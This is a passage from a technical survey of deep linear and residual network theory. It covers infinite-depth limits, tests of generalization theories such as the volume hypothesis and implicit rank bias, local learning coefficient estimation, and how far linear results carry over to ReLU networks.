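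If the branch scale is 1/L, the random parts add up to only 1/√L, which is 0.1 for a hundred layers. A very deep untrained network then passes its input on unchanged, and after training the signal follows a smooth curve described by an ordinary differential equation. To make up for the smaller branch scale, the learning rate must grow in proportion to L.

For one-layer blocks, repeating the one-step calculation with this rule gives an output of 0.100 instead of 0.272. The output is smaller by a factor of e because the rule leaves out the amplification by the random parts. This is essentially the only difference here, since a one-layer linear block is already linear in its own weights.

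Blocks of two layers differ in a more important way, because the updates to their two matrices can multiply each other. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (Chizat, 2026) studies branch scales of the form α/L and finds that the weights move by an amount proportional to 1/α. With α = 1, they move enough for the product of the two updates to matter. When α is large but still much smaller than √L, the signal remains smooth but each block behaves as if it were linear in its weights, a form of lazy training that Chizat calls the lazy ODE regime. When α is of order √L, the random diffusion returns. Chizat notes that language models trained with the 1/L scale can perform very well even though their first pass is close to the identity.

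Chizat also shows that very deep networks behave as if they were infinitely wide inside each block. For a fixed embedding width and a fixed number of steps, the distance from the limit is of order 1/L + 1/√(mL), where m is the hidden width of a block. The second term is the sampling error. It depends only on the product mL, so 100 blocks with one hidden unit each have the same sampling error as one block with 100 hidden units. Chizat compares this to stochastic gradient descent, with 1/L as the learning rate and m as the batch size. The network averages over random weights as the signal passes through its layers, much as stochastic gradient descent averages over random batches during training.

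### The linear case worked out

Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, let the embedding width n grow as well. For two-layer blocks, with gradient clipping and a fixed number of steps, they prove an error of order

1/L + √(n/(mL)) + 1/√n

The limiting equations generally involve averages over random fields. When the blocks are linear, these averages reduce to explicit formulas, and the first step is short enough to do by hand.

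Take one input and one output, a target of 1, starting weights of unit variance and learning rates of 0.1 for both matrices of each block, after the theory's scaling with network size. Before training, an entry of the hidden vector has the value X that the embedding gives it, and it keeps this value through every layer. Let Z be the unembedding weight that reads the same entry. After one step, the entry at a fraction z of the depth is

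X + 0.2 z Z

The signal drifts in a straight line towards the direction that the unembedding reads, with no random walk. The output is the average of the signal times Z at z = 1. Since X and Z are independent, this average equals 0.2, and each matrix in the block contributes half of it. In the second step, the updates to the two matrices start to multiply each other. By the same equations, this adds less than 1% to the signal's movement at this learning rate, so a linear test needs larger steps or longer training to distinguish the lazy regime from the full one.

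If the embedding weights are Gaussian, the hidden entries stay Gaussian throughout training, so it is enough to track their covariances. These obey linear differential equations in depth, which a computer solves once per training step. Chaintron and colleagues compared the solution with a linear network of 200 blocks, both widths equal to 1,000, trained on one example. The distribution of the hidden entries matched the prediction at steps 0, 4 and 8. For such small problems, solving the equations took a few seconds, while training a very large network took more than 20 minutes. But the computation needed to solve the equations grows at least as the cube of the number of steps times the number of examples.

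Because the linear limit is known exactly, the distance to it could also be measured directly. After five steps, the error in the last hidden vector followed the predicted dependence on n, m and L. The fitted formula gives an error of about 0.05 for the network of 200 blocks.

*Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (Chaintron, Chizat and Maass, 2026) simplifies the limit and weakens the conditions in the same team's earlier paper. The earlier paper needed clipping and blocks at least about as wide as the embedding, while this one requires only that n be much smaller than mL, up to logarithmic factors. It also shows that the limit is ordinary gradient descent on a network of continuous depth with Gaussian starting weights, so the equations no longer have to include the correlations between training steps. The hidden vector stays in the space spanned by the embedding and unembedding. With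 one input and one output, that space is the plane of X and Z from the example, however wide the network is. The result does not cover the diffusing limit at branch scale 1/√L, and Bordelon and Pehlevan's description of that limit still needs the full history of training.

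## Testing a theory of generalization on linear networks

For many linear networks, the formulas in the earlier sections give the training curve, the test error or the solution with the lowest penalty in advance. Anyone can test a theory of generalization by comparing its prediction for one of these networks with the known answer. If the two disagree, the theory needs at least an extra condition, such as a restriction to particular activation functions.

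### The procedure

The first step is to derive a number or an ordering from the theory. "Skip connections improve generalization" is too vague to test. A testable version is that a network that starts at the identity has lower test error than a plain network with small starting weights when the data miss some input directions and the teacher's average strength in those directions is above ½. A bound that depends only on the architecture gives no such prediction.

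The next step is to choose a teacher and a regime with a known answer. The example above needs only noiseless data and a symmetric teacher. It is worth using two teachers that suit different networks, such as one close to the identity and one of low rank.

Four networks, trained on the same examples, make up the controls:

- Linear regression with a single layer. An effect that appears here does not need depth.
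- A plain network with small starting weights.
- A plain network that starts at the identity, with the same random numbers added as in the residual network.
- The residual network.

With one-layer blocks and no weight decay, the last two should give the same curves, so a gap between them suggests a mistake in the code. With two-layer blocks, a gap is a real effect of the skip.

Only one factor should change at a time, but changing the depth can also change the starting strength u0. If every layer starts at 0.01, going from two layers to four lowers u0 from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸. Isolating depth requires holding u0 fixed and letting each layer's starting value vary with depth.

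Repeating the run over random seeds matters more for linear networks than it usually does, because some outcomes depend on the initialization. A balanced plain network with square layers can't change the sign of its determinant during training, and that sign is equally likely to start positive or negative. With three seeds, there is a 25% chance that all of them have the same sign. With eight, the chance is below 1%. Averaging over seeds would blur the two outcomes, so the runs need to be plotted individually.

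Finally, the comparison should use the constants chosen before the run. The two-layer formula fits almost any S-shaped learning curve if the time axis can be rescaled. The comparison tests the formula only if the formula must also predict when the curve rises.

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Crediting the skip for a better starting point | The advantage disappears when the plain network starts at the identity |
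| Stopping on a plateau | The training error is flat but well above its known minimum |
| Steps that are too large | The balance between neighbouring layers drifts, and halving the step changes the result |
| Measuring test error only at the end | The ordering of two networks reverses at the best stopping time |
| Using one convenient teacher | The ordering reverses for a teacher of a different rank |
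| Leaving weight decay on | The two identity-start networks disagree |
| Accepting a loose fit to the training data | The test error changes as the tolerance shrinks |
| Refitting constants for each run | The fitted values change when only the seed or the width does |

### Whether generalization needs gradient descent

Most researchers credit gradient descent with finding a good solution when a network with more weights than examples still does well on new inputs. The rival volume hypothesis holds that, among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalize take up far more space than those that don't, so almost any way of finding a fit will work. The direct test, called "guess and check", is to draw random weights until a draw fits the training data, then measure its test error.

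Experiments on nonlinear networks had conflicting results. Chiang and colleagues found guess and check about as good as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in that experiment and found guess and check worse, most clearly in wide networks. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied the question in plain linear networks, where they could both prove theorems and run experiments.

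The teacher was a 5 × 5 matrix with a single mode. The student was trained on 15 measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's 25 entries, and the team computed its test error on the 10 remaining independent measurements. They compared gradient descent from small initial weights with guess and check, and ran each setting with eight seeds. They also included a baseline that draws one set of weights without using the data.

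With two layers, guess and check got worse as the network widened, until it was no better than the baseline. Gradient descent did well at every width. When the team fixed the width at five and added layers, up to ten, guess and check improved and approached the performance of gradient descent.

Both trends follow from the distribution of a random product of matrices. In a very wide two-layer network, each entry of W_2W_1 is a sum of many independent terms, so the 25 entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers. Fitting 15 measurements then gives no information about the other 10. If the weights in each matrix have variance 1 divided by its number of columns, every entry of the product has variance 0.2. The expected test error per measurement is then about 0.24, six times that of a student that always outputs zero.

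Depth has the opposite effect, because a product of many random matrices stretches one direction much more than the others. For 5 × 5 Gaussian matrices, each extra layer multiplies the typical ratio of the second-strongest mode to the strongest by about 0.87. A deep random product is therefore close to rank one before training, which suits a rank-one teacher. With 100 × 100 matrices the factor is 0.995, so a wide network needs far more layers to get as close to rank one.

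Alexander and colleagues proved both trends. As the width grows, the chance that a draw that fits the training data also generalizes approaches the chance for a draw that ignores the data, with a gap of order 1/√width. As the depth grows, the chance that a draw that fits the data generalizes badly falls as 1/depth. The depth theorem assumes that the teacher has rank one and that each random product is rescaled to norm 1. The width theorem fixes the tolerance for a fit in advance, so guess and check might still generalize with a much stricter tolerance. Testing stricter tolerances takes a lot of computation, though. In a wide network, with a tolerance of 0.01 on the mean squared training error, roughly one draw in a hundred million would fit 15 orthonormal measurements.

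A newer theorem seems to contradict the width result. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) study ReLU networks whose weights are drawn uniformly from those that fit the data. They prove that if a small network of width w and depth d can compute the teacher, a random student of width W and depth D predicts wrongly with probability at most of order wdWD divided by the number of examples, up to logarithmic factors. For a teacher of width 5 and depth 2 and a student of width 1,000 and depth 10, wdWD is 100,000, while the student has about 9 million weights.

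The proof counts the ways to embed the small network in the large one. A ReLU unit with a sufficiently negative bias outputs zero for every input. Its outgoing weights then have no effect and can take any value, so the solutions that contain the small network fill a large volume. A linear unit contributes almost nothing only if either its incoming or its outgoing weights are all near zero, which leaves little volume. Alexander and colleagues assume an activation that is symmetric about the origin, such as a linear or tanh function, so their width theorem doesn't cover ReLU. They also tried Leaky ReLU, which scales negative values down instead of setting them to zero, and guess and check again got worse with width. With ordinary ReLU, their search took too many draws to finish.

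The two results are also compatible because Madhow and Wang's bound grows in proportion to the student's width when the number of examples is fixed, so it eventually exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The amount of training data may explain the earlier conflict too. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the conflicting experiments had used data sets of different sizes. They estimated how many weight settings of binary networks reach each combination of training and test accuracy, and found that the advantage of gradient learning over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows.

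The linear test therefore refutes the strong form of the volume hypothesis, the claim that the choice of training method never matters, but it doesn't show that gradient descent is always necessary.

Alexander and colleagues describe only plain networks. For one-layer blocks, drawing each trained part A around zero is the same as drawing each plain layer around the identity. With branch scale 1/√L, the combined effect of the layers' random parts on the signal does not grow with depth. The modes of a random residual network should therefore keep comparable strengths, and adding layers should not help guess and check on a rank-one teacher. The width result should still hold if the network has random embedding and unembedding layers, because their product already has nearly independent entries. Neither prediction is a published result, but small experiments would be enough to check both.

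### Norm or rank without weight decay

Weight decay biases training toward maps with a low representation cost. Gradient descent is also biased without weight decay, and theorists have disagreed about whether this bias amounts to minimizing a norm or the rank.

The usual test is matrix completion. The training data are some entries of a low-rank matrix, the student is a product of full-size matrices, and many completions fit the data. In 2017 Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent on two factors, with small steps and a start close to zero, finds the completion with the smallest nuclear norm, which is also the one weight decay favours in a two-layer network.

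*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) compared how well products of two, three and four matrices recovered random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10 from varying numbers of visible entries. The deeper products recovered the matrix from fewer entries. When entries were scarce, the true matrix was no longer the completion with the smallest nuclear norm, and gradient descent moved towards lower rank even though this increased the nuclear norm.

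The end-to-end equation in Cohen and Razin's notes explains the effect of depth. It applies to any loss, so it covers matrix completion, where the modes don't train independently. If a balanced network of L layers has learned strengths u_i, the part of its map that connects input direction j to output direction i moves at a speed proportional to

Σ u_i^(2(L−l)/L) u_j^(2(l−1)/L), summed over l = 1 to L

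Suppose the network has one mode of strength 3 and the rest have strength 0.01. With two layers, the existing mode changes 300 times as fast as a new one for the same gradient. With three layers, the factor is about 2,000. A deeper network therefore relies more on the modes it already has to fit the data.

In 2020 Razin and Cohen gave a counterexample to the idea that norms explain generalization. According to Hou and colleagues, Razin and Cohen found tasks on which every norm of the factorization goes to infinity while its rank falls towards its minimum.

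A 2 × 2 matrix shows how this happens. Suppose the data fix both off-diagonal entries at 1 and the lower right entry at 0, but leave the upper left entry w unknown. Every matrix that fits has determinant −1. Its nuclear norm is √(w² + 4), which is smallest at w = 0, where the matrix has two modes of strength 1. As w grows, the second mode shrinks relative to the first, and the matrix gets closer to rank one.

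If the starting weights are balanced and their product has a positive determinant, gradient flow can't change that sign, so the network can approach a fit but never reach one. By the time the loss (half the sum of the squared errors on the three known entries) is 0.00005, the off-diagonal entries are at least 0.99 and the lower right entry is at most 0.01. A positive determinant then requires the unknown entry w to be above 98. From a start with a negative determinant, the network can reach a fit. If the starting weights are also aligned with the two modes, it ends at exactly w = 0, the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. Whether an experiment supports or refutes the conjecture can therefore depend on the random seed.

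The outcome also depends on which entries are visible. The visible entries are connected if linking each row to every column where it has a visible entry joins all the rows and columns into one piece, as in the example. *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (2024) found that two-factor models tend towards low rank when the visible entries are connected, and towards low nuclear norm when they are not. Hiding the lower right entry of the 2 × 2 matrix disconnects the remaining visible entries. A two-layer network trained from very small random weights then ends with the same number c in both diagonal entries, where c lies between −1 and 1 and depends on the seed. The nuclear norm is 2 for every such c, the smallest possible, but the rank is almost always 2.

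On their 100 × 100 matrix of rank 3, Hou and colleagues also found that initializing two ordinary factors closer to zero made the learned singular values fall off faster. Changing the step size had no clear effect. In these tests, low rank describes the implicit bias of deep linear networks better than any norm does, provided that the initial weights are small and the data connect the rows and columns.

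No one appears to have published these experiments with skip connections, but the 2 × 2 example lets us predict the result. With one-layer blocks and A = 0, the network starts as the identity, which has determinant +1 and balanced layers, so it must diverge in the same way as Razin and Cohen's networks. For two layers, the gradient flow equations give w ≈ (6t)^(1/3) at late times, so w is only about 18 after 1,000 time units, when the loss is 0.0015. This slow growth would be easy to mistake for convergence.

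A two-layer block x + A_2A_1x behaves differently because it learns the correction M − I. The known entries of the correction are 1, 1 and −1. An upper left entry of −1 makes the correction rank one and gives it the smallest possible nuclear norm. When trained from very small weights, the block finds this solution. Adding the identity back gives w = 0, whereas a skip around one layer sends w to infinity. In general, the low-rank bias of a two-layer block applies to the difference from the identity, so a completion experiment with a low-rank teacher would put the residual network at a disadvantage, and one with a teacher of the form "identity plus low rank" would favour it.

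### Estimating the local learning coefficient

Several theories of generalization rest on a measure of a trained network's complexity. The number of weights is a poor measure because many different settings of the weights compute the same map. The local learning coefficient, λ, instead measures how quickly the volume of settings that fit well shrinks as the required fit gets better. Near a minimum, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ, up to logarithmic factors. A smaller λ means that more settings near the minimum fit almost as well, and that the network is simpler.

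For a loss that curves upwards in every direction, λ is half the number of weights. In the two-weight network with loss ½(1 − ab)², the minima form a curve and the loss rises only for moves away from it, so λ is ½ instead of 1. This coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, where the expected excess test error with P examples is λ/P to leading order. That result holds for predictions averaged over all weights in proportion to their probability given the data, but gradient descent does not choose weights this way.

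Nobody can compute λ exactly for a large nonlinear network, so researchers estimate it. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start at the trained weights w* and take many noisy gradient steps, with a weak pull back towards w*. They then average how far the loss has risen and multiply by P/ln P:

λ̂ = (P / ln P) × (average loss during sampling − loss at w*)

With a million examples, the multiplier is about 72,000, so a coefficient of 2,970 corresponds to an average rise in loss of only 0.041. The method has no guarantee for deep networks, because the known proofs that noisy gradient steps sample correctly require the loss to grow no faster than a quadratic, and the loss of a network with L layers is a polynomial of degree 2L in the weights.

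Deep linear networks provide the missing check, because Miki Aoyagi published a formula for their smallest λ in 2024. For L layers of width n and a teacher of rank r, it reduces to

λ = r(2n − r)/2 + (L + 1)(n − r)²/(4L)

plus a remainder of at most L/16. With width 100, it gives the following values.

| Layers | Weights | Teacher of rank 5 | Rank 50 | Rank 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
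| 2 | 20,000 | 3,872 | 4,688 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 2,970 | 4,438 | 5,000 |

Adding layers never raises the coefficient, and lowers it when the teacher has low rank. With 100,000 examples from the rank-5 teacher, the Bayesian excess error is about 0.03 for ten layers and 0.05 for one.

Lau and colleagues' estimates of the local learning coefficient closely matched the exact values for linear networks of up to 100 million weights. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) built the test networks by drawing the number of layers, the widths and the weights at random, then reducing each matrix to a random lower rank with probability ½. The estimates stayed accurate when computed at weights found by stochastic gradient descent instead of the teacher network's weights. During training from small initial weights, the estimate rose each time the loss dropped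 and the network learned another mode.

This test has a flaw, which Furman and Lau acknowledge. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest λ over all minima, while the estimator measures λ at one of them. With two layers of width 100 and a teacher of rank 5, λ is 3,872 if both layers have rank 5. If the first layer is invertible, one can change variables from W_2 to W_2W_1, and the loss becomes a quadratic bowl in 10,000 of the weights, so λ is half that number, 5,000. Both networks compute the same map, and an estimator that gave 5,000 for the second would be right but would look 29% too high compared with the formula.

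Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed the flaw by building minima whose own λ they could calculate. Some were "special" minima, where every layer has the same rank as the teacher and λ is smallest, and others were "generic", where λ is usually larger. They tested five sampling methods on 100 problems of each kind, with a million examples and 50,000 steps per run. On large networks at special minima, the best methods rescaled each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, as common optimisers do, and were accurate over a wider range of step sizes than the original method. Many of the original method's runs diverged at the step sizes where its averages were accurate.

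Accuracy also depended on the kind of minimum. The original method was accurate at generic minima but underestimated λ at special ones. The rescaled methods overestimated λ at generic minima, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. Computing λ at generic minima becomes so demanding that those tests stopped at about 10,000 weights, while tests at special minima reached 100 million. On the larger networks, the rescaled methods were also better at ranking minima by λ, which matters because most applications use λ only for comparisons.

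The estimator therefore gives about the right value in large plain linear networks if the step size is tuned, but its bias depends on the kind of minimum. For nonlinear networks, exact values are still missing, but bounds are beginning to appear. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds on λ and works through an example with four tanh units, where the true function needs only one. An estimate clearly above such a bound would reveal a sampling error.

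Lau and colleagues also estimated λ for ResNet18, an image classifier with skip connections. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the estimate and raised the test accuracy. The exact values of λ are not known for that network, so the result shows only that the estimates moved in the expected direction.

Linear networks with one-layer skips don't need a new benchmark, because W = I + A is a smooth, invertible change of variables, and Lau and colleagues proved that such changes leave λ unchanged. The estimator is also unaffected, since it uses only gradients and distances from w*, which are the same for W and A. If the blocks have a branch scale, λ still doesn't change, but the same sampling noise changes the map by a different amount, so the step size and the pull towards w* need adjusting.

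For a two-layer block, Aoyagi's formula applies to the correction M − I. With width 100, the values are:

| Teacher | Plain network, two layers | One residual block of two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Five modes of strength 3 | 3,872 | 5,000 |
| Identity plus a correction of rank 5 | 5,000 | 3,872 |
| Identity | 5,000 | 3,750 |

A stack of several two-layer blocks is no longer a plain product of matrices, so the formula does not cover it. These networks would make a good next benchmark, but someone would first have to derive their exact coefficients.

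Exact values also make it possible to test whether λ predicts the test error of a single trained network. One test is to train ten layers of width 100 on a symmetric teacher of rank 5, with enough noiseless data to determine the map. A plain network that starts from tiny balanced weights ends with layers of nearly rank 5, where λ is 2,970. If the last layer starts at zero and the others at the identity, the first nine layers stay invertible, and λ is 5,000. If all layers start at the identity, λ has no clear value after a reasonable training time, because after 1,000 time units each layer still passes 58% of the signal in the directions that the teacher ignores. The first two networks compute the same map, so they have the same test error, even though λ is more than two thirds larger for the second.

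## Judging whether a result carries over to nonlinear networks

In Orhan and Pitkow's linear analysis, the whole benefit of skip connections comes from a better starting point. They found this explanation inadequate in their experiments on ReLU networks. This is the clearest case of a linear result that does not carry over, but only some of the experiments can separate the effect of a better starting point from other benefits.

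### Skip connections around a ReLU

In Orhan and Pitkow's nonlinear networks, the skip goes around the ReLU:

output = x + ReLU(Ax + b)

In a nonlinear layer, no shift of A can produce the added x, so setting W = I + A no longer turns the layer into a plain one. Skips also affect the singularities differently. A unit whose trained incoming weights are all zero still passes on its skip input, and two units with identical trained weights still receive different skip inputs. Orhan and Pitkow conclude that skips remove these singularities from nonlinear networks, whereas in linear networks they only move them.

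In one study, researchers trained fully connected networks with 20 or 30 hidden layers of 128 units on CIFAR images. They mostly measured training accuracy because they were studying optimisation. The residual network learned faster than the plain one, and early in training the matrix of second derivatives of its loss had fewer eigenvalues near zero. They also trained 100 plain networks that differed only in their random seeds. The ten that trained worst were closer to singularities than the ten that trained best.

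To test whether initialization alone explained the gap between residual and plain networks, Orhan and Pitkow subtracted the identity from the residual network's initial weights. In a linear network, this cancels the skip connections at initialization, so the network starts out the same as a plain one. The ReLU network lost only a little accuracy, and they took this as evidence that initialization cannot be the main explanation.

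A short calculation that is not in the paper weakens this conclusion. With initial weights G and zero biases, the altered layer computes x + ReLU(Gx − x), which in each unit is the larger of Gx and x. A plain layer starts with the larger of Gx and 0. Hidden values are never negative in these networks, so no value can shrink as it passes through the altered network. Orhan and Pitkow's measurements are consistent with this, since gradients faded in the early layers of the plain network but not in those of the altered one. No starting weights could have cancelled the skip, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The experiment shows that the benefit of a residual start is hard to remove, but not how well a plain network would do with a good start.

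Orhan and Pitkow's tests of other skip matrices are more informative. In a linear network, replacing the identity skip with a random orthogonal matrix only rotates the task. In their ReLU networks, those with dense orthogonal skips trained slightly better than those with identity skips on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They explain that when a ReLU unit outputs zero, an identity skip carries nothing to the matching unit in the next layer, while a dense skip mixes in the units that are still active. They also found that training got worse as they made the skip vectors less orthogonal. A linear network would also train more slowly with such skips, because they pass on some directions only weakly, so this result does not separate the two explanations.

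Another experiment removed singularities without skip connections. The team drew a random target for each unit's bias and penalised deviations from it, which makes units distinguishable and keeps more of them active. This clearly improved the plain network, while an ordinary penalty that pulls biases towards zero did not help. The residual network still did better, but adding one batch normalization layer (which recentres and rescales a layer's values) nearly closed the gap. On CIFAR-100, the tuned targets had a mean of 0.91 and a spread of only 0.03. Such similar targets barely distinguish the units, so the gain there probably came from keeping units active, which makes the network closer to linear.

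Whether the linear argument carries over depends on the position of the ReLU. He and colleagues apply the last ReLU of a block after adding the skip, so a one-layer block computes ReLU(x + Ax), which equals ReLU((I + A)x). The linear argument therefore holds exactly, and the skip can only change where training starts. Their plain networks already started with healthy gradients, which may be why they saw no advantage from skips around a single layer.

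### Gradients that depend on the input

In a linear network, the slope of the output with respect to a hidden unit is the same for every input. In a ReLU network, it changes whenever a unit switches on or off. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs in untrained networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units per layer. With one hidden layer, the slope changed gradually from one input to the next. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and neighbouring inputs had unrelated slopes. A 50-layer residual network fell between the two.

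Counting active units explains why skip connections slow the loss of correlation between gradients for different inputs. Suppose each input activates half the units in a layer, and any two inputs both activate a quarter of them. With weights of variance 2/n, a layer of width n preserves the average squared gradient but halves the average product of the gradients for two different inputs, so their correlation after L layers is 1/2^L. With a skip around each layer, the average squared gradient doubles and the average product is multiplied by 3/2, so the correlation falls by only a quarter per layer.

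| Layers | Linear network | Plain ReLU network | ReLU network with skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 1 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |

*Correlation between the gradients for two typical inputs before training, without normalization.*

Skip connections alone therefore slow the decay but do not prevent it. With batch normalization and a branch scale of 0.1, the same theory gives a correlation of about 0.7 after 100 layers. The assumption about shared units holds on average only with batch normalization. Without normalization, units in deep layers respond more and more alike, so the plain column in the table overstates the decay.

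Balduzzi and colleagues also designed a start that avoids shattering. It relies on the identity

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z

Pairs of units with opposite weights can make a ReLU network compute a linear function at initialization. In preliminary experiments, networks of about 200 layers could be trained from this "looks linear" initialization without skip connections. This is evidence that initialization matters a great deal in nonlinear networks too, although Orhan and Pitkow's result with an altered initialization points the other way. Balduzzi and colleagues analysed gradient shattering only in untrained networks and leave open how it affects training.

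### Bad minima from a slight bend

Linear networks trained on squared error have no bad local minima. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) proved in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* that even a slight nonlinearity in the activation function can create them. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of at least two units, one output, and an activation with different slopes for positive and negative inputs. If no linear function fits the data exactly and no two inputs are the same, such a network has infinitely many bad local minima.

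An example with three data points shows how the proof works. The inputs −1, 0 and 1 have the correct outputs 1, 0 and 1. The best straight line is the constant 2/3, with a summed squared error of 2/3. A network with two hidden units that both compute ReLU(x + 2), zero outgoing weights and an output bias of 2/3 produces this line. Both units are active on all three inputs and stay active after any small change to the weights, so the network remains linear on the data. No small change can therefore reduce the error, even though ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) fits all three points exactly.

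The same bad local minimum exists even when the activation is nearly linear, with slopes of 1.01 and 1. At that minimum, the network computes exactly the function that a linear network would learn. The exact fit is 100 times the sum of two units, so it needs large outgoing weights and lies far from the linear solution.

For tanh, sigmoid and other common activations, Yun and colleagues give a weaker result, a single data set that the network could fit exactly but on which it still has a bad minimum. Both results concern the shape of the loss surface and don't establish whether gradient descent ends up in the bad minima. They do show that ReLU networks can have bad minima even though linear networks have none.

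Hardt and Ma conjectured that near the identity the situation is better. Hardt and Ma saw no fundamental obstacle to extending their theorem on critical points to residual blocks of the form x + V ReLU(Ux + b). Without a restriction on the biases, this conjecture fails for a simple reason. Set U and V to zero and every bias to −0.1. If the inputs are bounded, all units are off and stay off under small changes, so the loss is flat there whatever the target. (This counterexample is derived here and does not come from a published source.)

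A comparison with linear models does carry over. In *Are deep ResNets provably better than linear predictors?*, Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2019) proved that under two conditions every smooth critical point of a deep residual network either has a direction of downward curvature or is at least as good as the best linear predictor. One condition is that the final hidden features span all directions. The other is that the blocks after the first do not collectively use every direction of the hidden vector as input, which requires narrow blocks. The paper also gives six data points on which no local minimum of a plain network with one ReLU unit beats the best line, while a residual network with one ReLU unit can beat it. The gain is small. With the points displaced from a line by 1, the mean squared error falls from 0.533 to 0.518 or less. The residual network also has one more weight, so part of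 its advantage comes from being able to compute more functions.

### Theorems on skips in small ReLU networks

Two theorems from 2026 show that a skip can remove bad minima from a ReLU network with one hidden layer. In both, the skip is a learned linear path from the input straight to the output. In a linear network this path would solve the task by itself, so we cannot see the effect in the linear model.

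*Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) assumes Gaussian inputs and a ReLU teacher with positive output weights and hidden units whose input directions all lie in one plane. If the student has a linear skip connection and is at least as wide as the teacher, every local minimum with non-negative output weights fits the teacher exactly. Without the skip, the paper constructs a teacher with three hidden units for which students of every width from three upwards have a local minimum that does not fit the teacher.

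The proof uses ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2 to split every ReLU unit into an even part and a linear part. For Gaussian inputs, the plain network's loss is the loss of the even parts plus one eighth of the squared distance between the student's and the teacher's summed weight vectors. A plain student has to reduce both terms with the same weights, and can get stuck at a bad minimum as a result. With a learned skip connection, the linear path makes up the difference between the summed weight vectors, so the hidden units only have to fit the even part.

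Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, studied single-input classifiers that separate the training examples with the smallest possible weights. If the labels switch at least three times along the line, and the switches meet a mild condition on their positions, adding a skip with unpenalized weights leaves the best functions unchanged but makes every point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions a global optimum. In an example with four data points and four hidden units, the smallest penalty is 6, but without the skip the first-order conditions also hold on plateaus at 7 and 11. The skip removes these plateaus because, by the identity that Balduzzi and colleagues used, reversing a ReLU unit changes the output only by a linear function, which the skip can absorb.

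These networks are small, and their skips are trained paths around the whole network. The theorems do not cover identity skips around each block of a deep network.

### Where the linear predictions hold

Hardt and Ma's linear theory inspired them to train a nonlinear network of 27 residual blocks, each with two convolutions and one ReLU, without batch normalization or dropout. They initialized the convolution weights much closer to zero than usual, so every block started near the identity, and fixed the last layer at random values. The network's test error on CIFAR-10 was 6.38%, compared with 6.43% for the best residual network in He and colleagues' paper. On ImageNet, a version based on a 34-layer residual network had an error of 35.29%, compared with 25.03% for the original. Hardt and Ma attribute the higher ImageNet error to underfitting and suggest that a larger model would do better.

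The CIFAR-10 result shows that a network with little besides near-identity blocks can train well. It is weak evidence for the theorem, which concerns critical points and does not cover test error. The network also used two-layer blocks, for which the theorem fails at zero weights, and it had 13.6 million weights, about eight times as many as He and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network. Hardt and Ma report that the smaller starting weights helped training, but they give no comparison showing how much.

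Nam and colleagues offer a closer match between formula and experiment. They describe a task made up of many parity problems, which they call skills. Each skill asks whether an even or odd number of certain inputs is on, and some skills come up far more often than others. The model replaces the inputs of a two-layer linear network by the finished skill functions g_k:

f(x) = Σ a_k b_k g_k(x)

Each skill then follows the S-shaped curve of the one-mode equation, at a speed proportional to its frequency. If all skills start at the same strength, one that appears half as often takes twice as long to reach half strength. Calibrated on the most frequent skill alone, the model closely predicted when a two-layer ReLU network learned the others. It also predicted how performance depended on the number of examples and the width of the network.

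This is a quantitative prediction about a nonlinear network, so it is stronger evidence than Hardt and Ma's. But the linear model is given the skill functions, which the ReLU network has to learn. It predicts when the network learns each skill but doesn't explain how the network builds the features. Nam and colleagues argue that the approximation works because the skills' frequencies differ enough for the network to learn them one at a time. They chose a task with this property, so skills of similar frequency would be a harder test.

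The most careful extension concerns the first plateau. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese consider smooth activations such as tanh, which pass through zero with a positive slope. Suppose the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the rest at ordinary size. The time to leave the saddle is then proportional to

- 1/Γ for r = 1,
- ln(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2,
- ε^(−(r−2))/Γ for r of 3 or more,

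where Γ is the length of the average of y·x over the data, the linear correlation between outputs and inputs. These are the plateau laws of the deep linear network, with the number of small layers in place of the total depth. Halving ε doubles the wait when three layers start small and quadruples it when four do.

Near the saddle, all hidden values are close to zero, and a smooth activation is almost linear there, so the laws carry over. The balance between neighbouring layers is no longer exact and drifts at a rate set by zσ′(z) − σ(z), where σ is the activation and z is its input. For tanh this is about −⅔z³, which has a magnitude below one millionth at z = 0.01. ReLU preserves the balance exactly, but the theorem does not cover it because ReLU is not smooth at zero.

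Rawal and DeWeese fitted one constant for each r at the smallest starting scale ε and used it to predict the escape times at the other starting scales. The predictions agreed closely with simulated training. They then trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and computed Γ from the data. A constant fitted at a single MNIST setting predicted the escape times on both data sets for several made-up targets and starting scales. The same held for targets made from the class labels, with a separate constant.

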